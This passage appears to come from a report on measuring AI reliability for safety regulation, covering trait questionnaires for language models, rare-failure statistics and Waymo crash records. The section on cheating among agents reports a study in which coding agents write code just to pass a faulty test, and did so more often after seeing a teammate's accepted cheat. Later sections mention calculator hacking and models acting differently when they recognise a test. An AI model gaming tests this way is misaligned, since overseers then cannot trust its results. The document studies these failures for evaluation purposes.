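| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .70 | .70 | .64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .49 | .28 | .87 |
| Gemma 3 1B | .38 | .00 | 1.00 |

Models' sensitivity to rewording is a weak objection to these tests, because people also change their answers when items are reworded. Jung and colleagues gave both wordings of the items to 144 Americans, and most models were about as consistent as the participants. Sensitivity to the order of the options is a stronger objection, because reversing them has little effect on people. Some of the changes in models' answers, including Gemini's after the colon was replaced, could be ordinary sampling variation, because the study did not report how often answers changed when the prompt stayed the same.

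Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers when the punctuation changed, but changed every answer when the options were reversed. A model that always chose the same position in the list, regardless of the statement, would produce this pattern. Such a model would have perfect test-retest reliability, but its score would not measure racism.

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changes the situation instead of the test. Models completed a 60-item Big Five questionnaire under neutral conditions, then retook it after a prompt placed them in one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or described one of six life events, such as a divorce or job loss. The study collected 39,240 trait scores. The table gives intraclass correlations for single measurements. AutoGen and CAMEL are agent systems built on GPT-4o-mini.

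| System | Neutral conditions | After a situation was described |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .96 | .86 |
| AutoGen | .93 | .91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .87 | .79 |
| CAMEL | .75 | .65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .67 | .64 |

AutoGen's coefficient barely changed, but its conscientiousness score fell by almost 20 points in several of the places, on a scale with a maximum of 60. Its answers were different afterwards, though as consistent with each other as before. A supplier who quoted only the coefficients would make AutoGen look like one of the most stable systems in the study.

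The size of these shifts is uncertain. The prompt told the models to "immerse yourself fully in this situation", so a model that followed instructions well should have changed its answers. Yu and colleagues also repeated any set of runs that was too inconsistent, which raised the coefficients. The point changes in their text are also hard to reconcile with their tables. For example, the text reports that Claude Sonnet 4 lost more than 12 points of agreeableness after a divorce, while a table puts the average effect of divorce on its traits at 0.071.

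Instructions can move a model's trait score across most of its range. GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5 on extraversion when Yu and colleagues told it to have high extraversion, and 20.9 when they told it to have low extraversion. A trait score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, so an ambulance service that wrote its own instructions would have to measure the trait again instead of relying on the supplier's figure.

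### Whether scores predict conduct

Even a perfectly stable score is useful for safety only if it predicts what the system does. Jung and colleagues tested this by having 16 of their models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to people who described themselves as white or black, and give advice on moral dilemmas. They then compared the models' rankings by questionnaire score with their rankings by behaviour on these tasks.

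The correlations were weakly positive or negative for every trait. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score on the questionnaire, but its letters had the strongest gender stereotypes of all 16 models, measured by how often words such as "warm" or "leader" appeared in letters for each sex. Larger models in a family tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but favour white users more in their housing advice. With only 16 models, a rank correlation weaker than about .5 could easily be due to chance, and each trait had only one practical task. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the scores are poor predictors than that they are reliably misleading.

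On the questionnaires, models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism (a correlation of .47), as people do. But this correlation is between two sets of answers, so it doesn't show that the answers predict behaviour. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive subjects trigger a model's safety training, whereas a request for a reference letter does not. A triage system might likewise agree with the statement "I always escalate when unsure" because training rewarded answers of that kind, yet leave a caller with vague chest pain in the queue instead of escalating the call.

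In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether more specific questions would better predict a model's behaviour. They compared a Big Five questionnaire with one based on the theory of planned behaviour, which measures a person's attitudes and intentions towards one particular action. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the specific version was about intending to flip cards carefully in a card game. Eleven models answered both questionnaires and performed four tasks under up to 54 combinations of temperature, seed and prompt. The researchers calculated whether each model's behaviour changed along with its answers across these combinations.

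The table gives the average correlations for the specific questions. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two set-ups.

| Behaviour | Questions and task in one conversation | In separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up with behaviour in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Giving in to group pressure | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
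| Taking risks in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, with correlations no stronger than .07, whether the model was tested in the same conversation or a separate one. The specific questions predicted behaviour much better when the model could still see its own answers. In separate conversations, which are closer to real use, they still predicted honesty but not responses to group pressure. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had influenced how the models responded to pressure. Asking a triage system about its caution immediately before a test call could therefore make it more cautious than it would be in service.

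Stereotyped associations were very stable but, contrary to expectation, they were stronger when a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. A regulator who required a high score for that intention would therefore favour models with more stereotyped associations.

Even the honesty result is modest, since a correlation of .53 accounts for only 28% of the variance in behaviour. The correlation also varied greatly between models. Across the four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, while Qwen 235B's fell from .72 to −.14. Giving the models detailed characters made their answers steadier but did not make their behaviour match those answers in any of the other nine.

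Noise in the questionnaires does not seem to be the main cause. Lin explains that a test's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so the maximum is .63 for a reliability of .40 and .95 for a reliability of .90. A highly repeatable questionnaire could therefore predict conduct well if it measured something that governed conduct.

### Traits and situations in people

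Psychologists have argued about a similar gap in people for decades. Kocielnik and colleagues cite Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* for the finding that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviour rarely exceed about .20, which corresponds to 4% of the variance. Intentions towards a specific action correlate more strongly with behaviour, at about .47. Yu and colleagues cite a later article by Mischel for what they describe as a consensus that behaviour depends on both the person and the situation.

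A regulator needs a trait test to predict a model's behaviour well enough to rely on. Defenders of these tests can fairly object that critics hold models to a standard of predictability that people don't meet either, but that doesn't make the predictions more reliable. The tests do sometimes work in people. Jung and colleagues point out that people who score higher for sexism give women fewer recommendations for management jobs. Their questionnaire failed to predict this behaviour in models.

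Mischel's side of the argument favours narrow dispositions over broad ones such as "cautious", which cover too much. A narrow disposition such as "escalates when a caller cannot describe the pain" specifies both the situation and the action, so a tester can check it by giving the system such calls, without asking it to describe itself. A disposition measured this way may not hold in new surroundings, and recent work on groups of AI agents suggests that for some models it does not.

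### Cheating among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break the instructions and cheat by writing code just to pass that test.

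When agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put such agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

A tester who measured this model in isolation would have found a strong disposition to follow the rule, and a regulator with a 10% limit on cheating would have approved it. Repeated runs would not have given a warning either. If the share of agents that cheat rose from 7% to 94%, the flip rate (the share of pairs of runs that differ in whether they cheat) would look slightly better, with its maximum falling from 13% to 11%.

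Small changes in the agents' situation had large effects on how often they cheated. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when the instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when the instructions left that sentence out. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. An accepted cheat in the record could also affect behaviour on a later problem. When Vaid gave some agents a second problem and emptied the record, the cheating rate was 70% for those whose first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% for those whose first record had been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

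In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which fits the effect of the added sentence. Alternatively, a teammate's code may show them how to break the rule. If so, some lone agents may have followed the rule only because they had not found a way to break it, and the 7% partly reflects their ability. Under either explanation, testing an agent in isolation may not predict its behaviour in deployment, where its surroundings may provide permission, a method or both.

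Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 were more consistent. All 84 reported the faulty test when they could see a cheat that had been accepted. This is what a stable disposition would look like, but the result covers only one kind of situation. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

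The experiments covered only programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They do not show that triage systems would copy each other's mistakes. But a triage system may well read a log of how other copies handled earlier calls, including urgent calls that they wrongly queued and the service then marked as closed. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. For an ambulance service, this would mean testing the system both with such logs and with an empty one.

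### The case for trait limits

The best argument for trait limits is that no one can list every situation in advance. A limit on how often a system may change its answer about chest pain does not protect a caller with a kind of emergency the testers overlooked. If caution were a real trait of the system, a limit on it would protect that caller too. A tester could check whether the trait is real by measuring escalation across several kinds of unclear call, then seeing whether the results predict escalation in a kind left out of the calculation. If a system passed repeatedly, a regulator would have some reason to trust it on new kinds of call, but less if those calls came with different instructions or surroundings.

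Questionnaires are also cheap. Running the full set used by Shao and colleagues five times in one language takes 785 very short replies, so a provider could do it every day. Behavioural tests cost more, but the practical tasks in Jung and colleagues' study were still inexpensive. All the answers from the two Gemini models, including those to the questionnaires, cost about $59.

Quick tests are most useful for noticing that a model has changed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4o after further training on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. The model answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire in the roles of 100 characters, ten times each. Its susceptibility, a measure of how much the answers depend on the character, rose by 88%, compared with 1% after similar training on secure code. Robustness, a measure of how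 steady the answers are over repetitions, fell by 77% after training on insecure code and by 57% after training on secure code, so it was a poorer sign of the harmful training.

To use such a test as an alarm, a service has to know how large a change in score must be to exceed noise. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) applies the standard error of measurement to this problem, using exam questions instead of traits. The researchers gave two pairs of older and newer models the same 2,000 questions ten times each, and used the variation between runs to judge which changes in accuracy were larger than noise. The same arithmetic works for a trait score. If each version's score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, and a change of less than about 5.5 points could be noise.

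A larger change still needs interpreting. In a workflow for psychological research on models, Lin warns that a test may not measure the same thing in two versions, in which case the scores are not comparable. For instance, the new version might respond that an item does not apply to an AI, where the old one answered it. A changed score is therefore a good reason to repeat the behavioural tests before the new version takes any calls. The tests are worth repeating even if the score is unchanged, because a questionnaire may miss a change in conduct.

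## The statistics of rare failures

A behavioural test with a few hundred calls may reveal a habit, such as leaving callers with vague chest pain in the queue, but it will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 calls. A service that takes a million calls a year would have about 100 such failures annually. A limit on variance would not catch the problem either, because a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each cardiac arrest has a flip rate of only 0.02% on cardiac arrests.

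### Quantile limits and expected shortfall

Failures also differ in severity. Suppose System C delays one ambulance in ten by 10 minutes, System D delays one in 1,000 by an hour, and neither causes any other delay.

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay (minutes) | 1 | 0.06 |
| Variance of the delay | 9 | 3.6 |
| Delay that no more than 1% of calls exceed | 10 | 0 |
| Average delay in the worst 1% of calls | 10 | 6 |
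| Average delay in the worst 0.1% of calls | 10 | 60 |

System D has the smaller average delay and the smaller variance, but its worst delay is six times as long. With that average and variance, no more than one call in 1,000 can be an hour late. But the variance doesn't limit how long a delay can be, and a variance of 3.6 is also compatible with a ten-hour delay on one call in 100,000.

A quantile limit caps the share of cases in which the loss exceeds a set level. For example, a service might require that no more than 1% of calls be delayed by over 5 minutes. System C would fail. System D would pass because it delays only 0.1% of calls, and it would still pass if those delays lasted ten hours.

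Expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst 1%. It does depend on how long the delays are. If System D's delays grew from one hour to ten, its expected shortfall for the worst 1% of calls would rise from 6 minutes to 60. But the choice of share matters, since System D looks better than System C on the worst 1% and much worse on the worst 0.1%. Expected shortfall is also hard to estimate for a small share, because a test of 10,000 calls has only ten calls in its worst 0.1%.

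### The rule of three

Testers often see no failures at all, and then have to work out how high the failure rate could still be. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three.

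| Limit on failures | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

The rule shows that a small test with no failures can rule out little. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, all 84 agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test after seeing an accepted cheat. With 95% confidence, this result excludes only cheating rates above about 3.5% in that situation.

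A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. A system has to be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass with no failures. One that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, a system would have to fail no more than once in about 134,000 cases.

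An ambulance service could run a triage system 30,000 times cheaply, but someone would have to establish the right answer for each call. If the limit applies to missed cardiac arrests, the test needs 30,000 calls about cardiac arrests. If one call in 100 is about a cardiac arrest, the service would have to collect 3 million calls to get that many.

### Testing for very high reliability

Engineers commonly require critical systems on airliners to fail less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), by two NASA researchers, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

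Systems that receive few inputs are an exception, because testers can supply the inputs faster than they would arrive in service. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 1.3 years. A triage system is more like this than like a flight computer, which processes ten or more inputs a second. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

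They also examine two ways to shorten the test. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one of their example programs, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But testers cannot confirm that the failures are independent, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. A service that checks one company's model with another's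 relies on the same assumption, but on Humanity's First Exam, models from different companies tended to fail the same prompts.

Butler and Finelli conclude that industry must either relax its requirements to a level it can test or give up trying to measure such reliability by experiment, and they find neither option appealing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate (a prior) and updates it on the evidence. An observer with no initial opinion who sees t hours of clean operation should expect the system to survive another s hours with this probability:

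t / (t + s)

After t hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is therefore only 50%. An observer must already have seen a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of seeing a billion more.

An observer with a stronger prior needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In the simplest version of their model, a prior counts as b hours of failure-free operation already seen. After t hours of testing without a failure, the system has even odds of lasting another b + t hours. For even odds of lasting a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the prior must count as 999,000 hours.

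Other evidence, such as a development method's track record, adds less than engineers might hope. If a method has succeeded in all ten attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next product an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that "no solution exists, at present" for confirming very high reliability in systems that depend on complex software.

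Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit this argument and find it still valid. They add that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. By then, cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but testers still had to trust the simulation and the program that judged each answer. The same applies to a triage test in which an AI model marks the decisions. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, also recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability.

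### Conservative Bayesian replies

A Bayesian argument depends on its prior, which an assessor can rarely justify in full. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of a few ranges, and then uses the least favourable prior that fits those statements.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an example in which an assessor who does not assume the exact shape of the prior for the failure probability needs about six to ten times as many tests. The assessor wants 99% confidence that a system will handle its next 46 demands without failure. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, requires 4,602 failure-free demands. If the assessor keeps only what that prior implies about three ranges of failure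 probability (below 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above), the requirement rises to 46,861. If one failure occurs during testing, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

The conservative approach gives better results if there is good reason to believe that the software has no faults. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of this and has no opinion about the failure probability if the software does have faults. After any number of clean demands, Salako and Muhammad's formula for such cases implies at least a 97.4% chance that the same number of further demands will also be clean. An observer with no initial opinion could claim only about 50%. But a single failure reduces the conservative figure to zero, because it proves that the software has a fault and the assessor has no other basis for confidence.

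This helps with a short program that engineers can analyse line by line, but is of little use for a language model, because nobody could reasonably be 90% sure that the model never makes a mistake.

Assessors can also build confidence during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for driverless cars, in which operators start with a small deployment and expand it as they accumulate operation without failures. Related methods let assessors reuse evidence from an earlier version if they can justify assuming that the new one is an improvement. An ambulance service could start with a few calls a day and expand in stages. To reuse evidence after each model update, it would have to justify assuming that the update was an improvement, because updates can also make a system worse.

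### Forecasting from the highest risk scores

A count of failures does not distinguish a near miss from an easy success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses more of the information in a test by estimating each query's risk score, the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails once in 1,000 runs will usually pass a single run, but it has a higher score than one that fails once in a million.

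The forecast then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, to extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test. The theory implies that, for many distributions, the highest values follow a simple pattern whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The forecast has four steps.

1. Convert each risk score p to ψ = −ln(−ln p), a scale on which the highest scores should follow a nearly straight line.
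2. Take the ten highest values of ψ and estimate how rare each is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest value, two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on.
3. Fit the line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries in deployment, extend the line to S = 1/n and convert ψ back to a probability.

Suppose a triage test gives a fitted line that passes through a risk of 0.01% for one call in 100 and 0.1% for one call in 1,000. On this line, the logarithm of the risk shrinks in magnitude by a quarter each time the calls become ten times rarer.

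| How rare the call is | Risk of a wrong decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 5.4% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

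Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The extreme value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

Small risks can add up across many queries, so the worst query is not the only concern. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude when based on a test of 1,000 queries.

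Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller trial that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000 beyond the largest tests, or 5,000 beyond the smallest, and a forecast for billions of queries would have to extrapolate much further.

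### Importance sampling

The forecast needs each query's risk score, which takes many runs to measure if the risk is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues show how much a single run can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They gave small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

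Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, draw answers from that version, and correct for the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and h(x) 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Then:

risk = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over answers drawn from the unsafe version

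Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version once in five. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. If each of those is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, it counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who took 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no failure. In the experiments, this method, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

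The method also showed how much risk depends on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the probability that the model Phi-4 would comply from about one in a million to 19%.

To estimate the risk over many queries, let F(τ) be the share of queries whose risk is no higher than τ. If n queries are independent, the probability that all of them are at or below τ is F(τ)ⁿ, so the chance that the worst one exceeds τ is:

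1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 exceeds τ, the chance of meeting at least one such query is 63% in 10,000 queries and 95% in 30,000. The second figure matches the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n queries with no failures.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. They split the requests at random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests. Predicting the risk of new kinds of request would be harder.

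The method requires access to the model's weights, so a service that rents its model would have to ask the provider to apply it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth and a fifth of the final prompts produce responses that cross the severity threshold, the estimated probability that a random prompt does so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

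The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the failure Eshra and colleagues measured on those two models was excessively long output, and a mathematical procedure assembled the prompts from tokens. They therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often failures happen in use.

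### Training a system to have a predictable tail

An extreme value forecast works only if the line fitted to the highest test scores also holds for more extreme scores, and if the test includes the kinds of case that will be riskiest in use. If a triage test has no calls about carbon monoxide poisoning, a line fitted to the scores from other calls cannot predict how the system will handle such a call.

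Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one of the larger misses.

Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest risks in the deployment from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecasting error.

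In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. The researchers used 44 prompts to forecast the worst leak among 891, a few of which were unusually effective attacks. The new training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. Training the model to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, in which an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, the new training reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance.

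A system whose rare failures are predictable is not necessarily safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard that stops training from raising the risk scores, the squared error of the forecasts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, the highest probability fell sharply. A regulator who required only accurate forecasts could therefore encourage developers to make more dangerous systems.

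The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their risk score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later in the reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from each of their trained 4-billion-parameter models and found no leaks, compared with 388 from the original model. By the rule of three, that supports a leak rate below about 1 in 2,700 on those prompts, if the replies are independent.

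### Assumptions that can fail

Repeated runs of the same scenario are often not independent. If a triage system handles 50 scenarios ten times each without a failure, the rule of three seems to give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/500, or 0.6%. But if the system always makes the same decision on a given scenario, the test has only 50 independent results and the bound is about 6%. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore use more scenarios and fewer runs of each, unless the aim is to measure the flip rate.

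Failures can also cluster when many copies receive the same faulty update or read the same misleading log. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor with weak evidence may even lose confidence as clean runs accumulate. A long series of clean runs may mean only that successes tend to follow one another, not that failures are rare.

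Test cases may also differ from those in service. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this at OpenAI. They had an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, then compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. Their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but found in 35.2.

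Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated tools and settings did not match the real ones. If they had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the upper bound that the rule of three gives when 100,000 replies contain no misbehaviour.

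Models sometimes recognise an artificial test and behave differently, but they showed signs of this about as rarely in the replays of real conversations as in ordinary use. An ambulance service could replay last month's calls to a new version of its system, but the recordings cannot show how a caller would have answered a question that only the new version asks.

All these estimates assume nobody is looking for the failure. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers. Ambulance callers rarely have a reason to look for failures, but companies bidding for a government contract do. Suppose an AI reviewer gives an undeservedly high score to one draft bid in 1,000. A bidder who can try 3,000 independent drafts on the same model has a 95% chance of finding such a draft, and will then submit it. The failure rate on ordinary bids would greatly understate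 the danger.

A deliberate search for failures tests the threat from attackers better than a random sample does. But Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. A service that faces both honest users and attackers would need both tests, and the results should be reported separately.

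## Records from AI systems in service

Records from AI systems in service include situations that are missing from the old cases used in replay tests. They also show what happened to the people involved and the effects of running thousands of copies at once. Driverless taxis have one of the largest public records of any safety-critical AI system.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, publishes its crash figures beside estimates for human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

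| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The counts are calculated from the differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rates are exact. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so chance adds little error to their rates, but bias may add more.

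Waymo's researchers estimated the human rates by dividing police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles by the miles people drove in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. Police never hear of an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

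The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and in 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

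Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers in *Rise of the machines*. They read the written account of every driverless-car crash reported to the US government from July 2021 to December 2024, and discarded the 78% they judged too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, the other vehicle ran into the Waymo.

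Both comparisons favour Waymo, but they differ considerably on San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busiest districts, whereas the institute's covers the whole urban area. The estimated reduction in injury crashes is 76% with the institute's method and 90% with Waymo's. A regulator who required a system to have "80% fewer injuries than human drivers" would therefore have to specify how to calculate the human rate.

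### What a crash rate can bound

Waymo has driven far enough to show a reduction in serious injuries, but not in deaths. In the institute's data, human drivers were in one fatal crash per 45 million miles, which would be about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

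Figures for a single city need similar care. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so a count of zero is strong evidence that the fleet does better. In Atlanta they would have had about two, so a fleet no better than human drivers would still have a 15% chance of recording none.

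None of these figures measures behavioural variance. No two trips present exactly the same case, so nobody can calculate a flip rate from them. Most wrong decisions don't cause a crash, and a rate of one crash per million miles could mean a wrong decision every 100,000 miles, if one in ten causes a crash, or every 1,000 miles, if only one in 1,000 does. The cars may also vary in ways that don't affect the crash rate, such as which lane they choose.

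### Faults that a whole fleet shares

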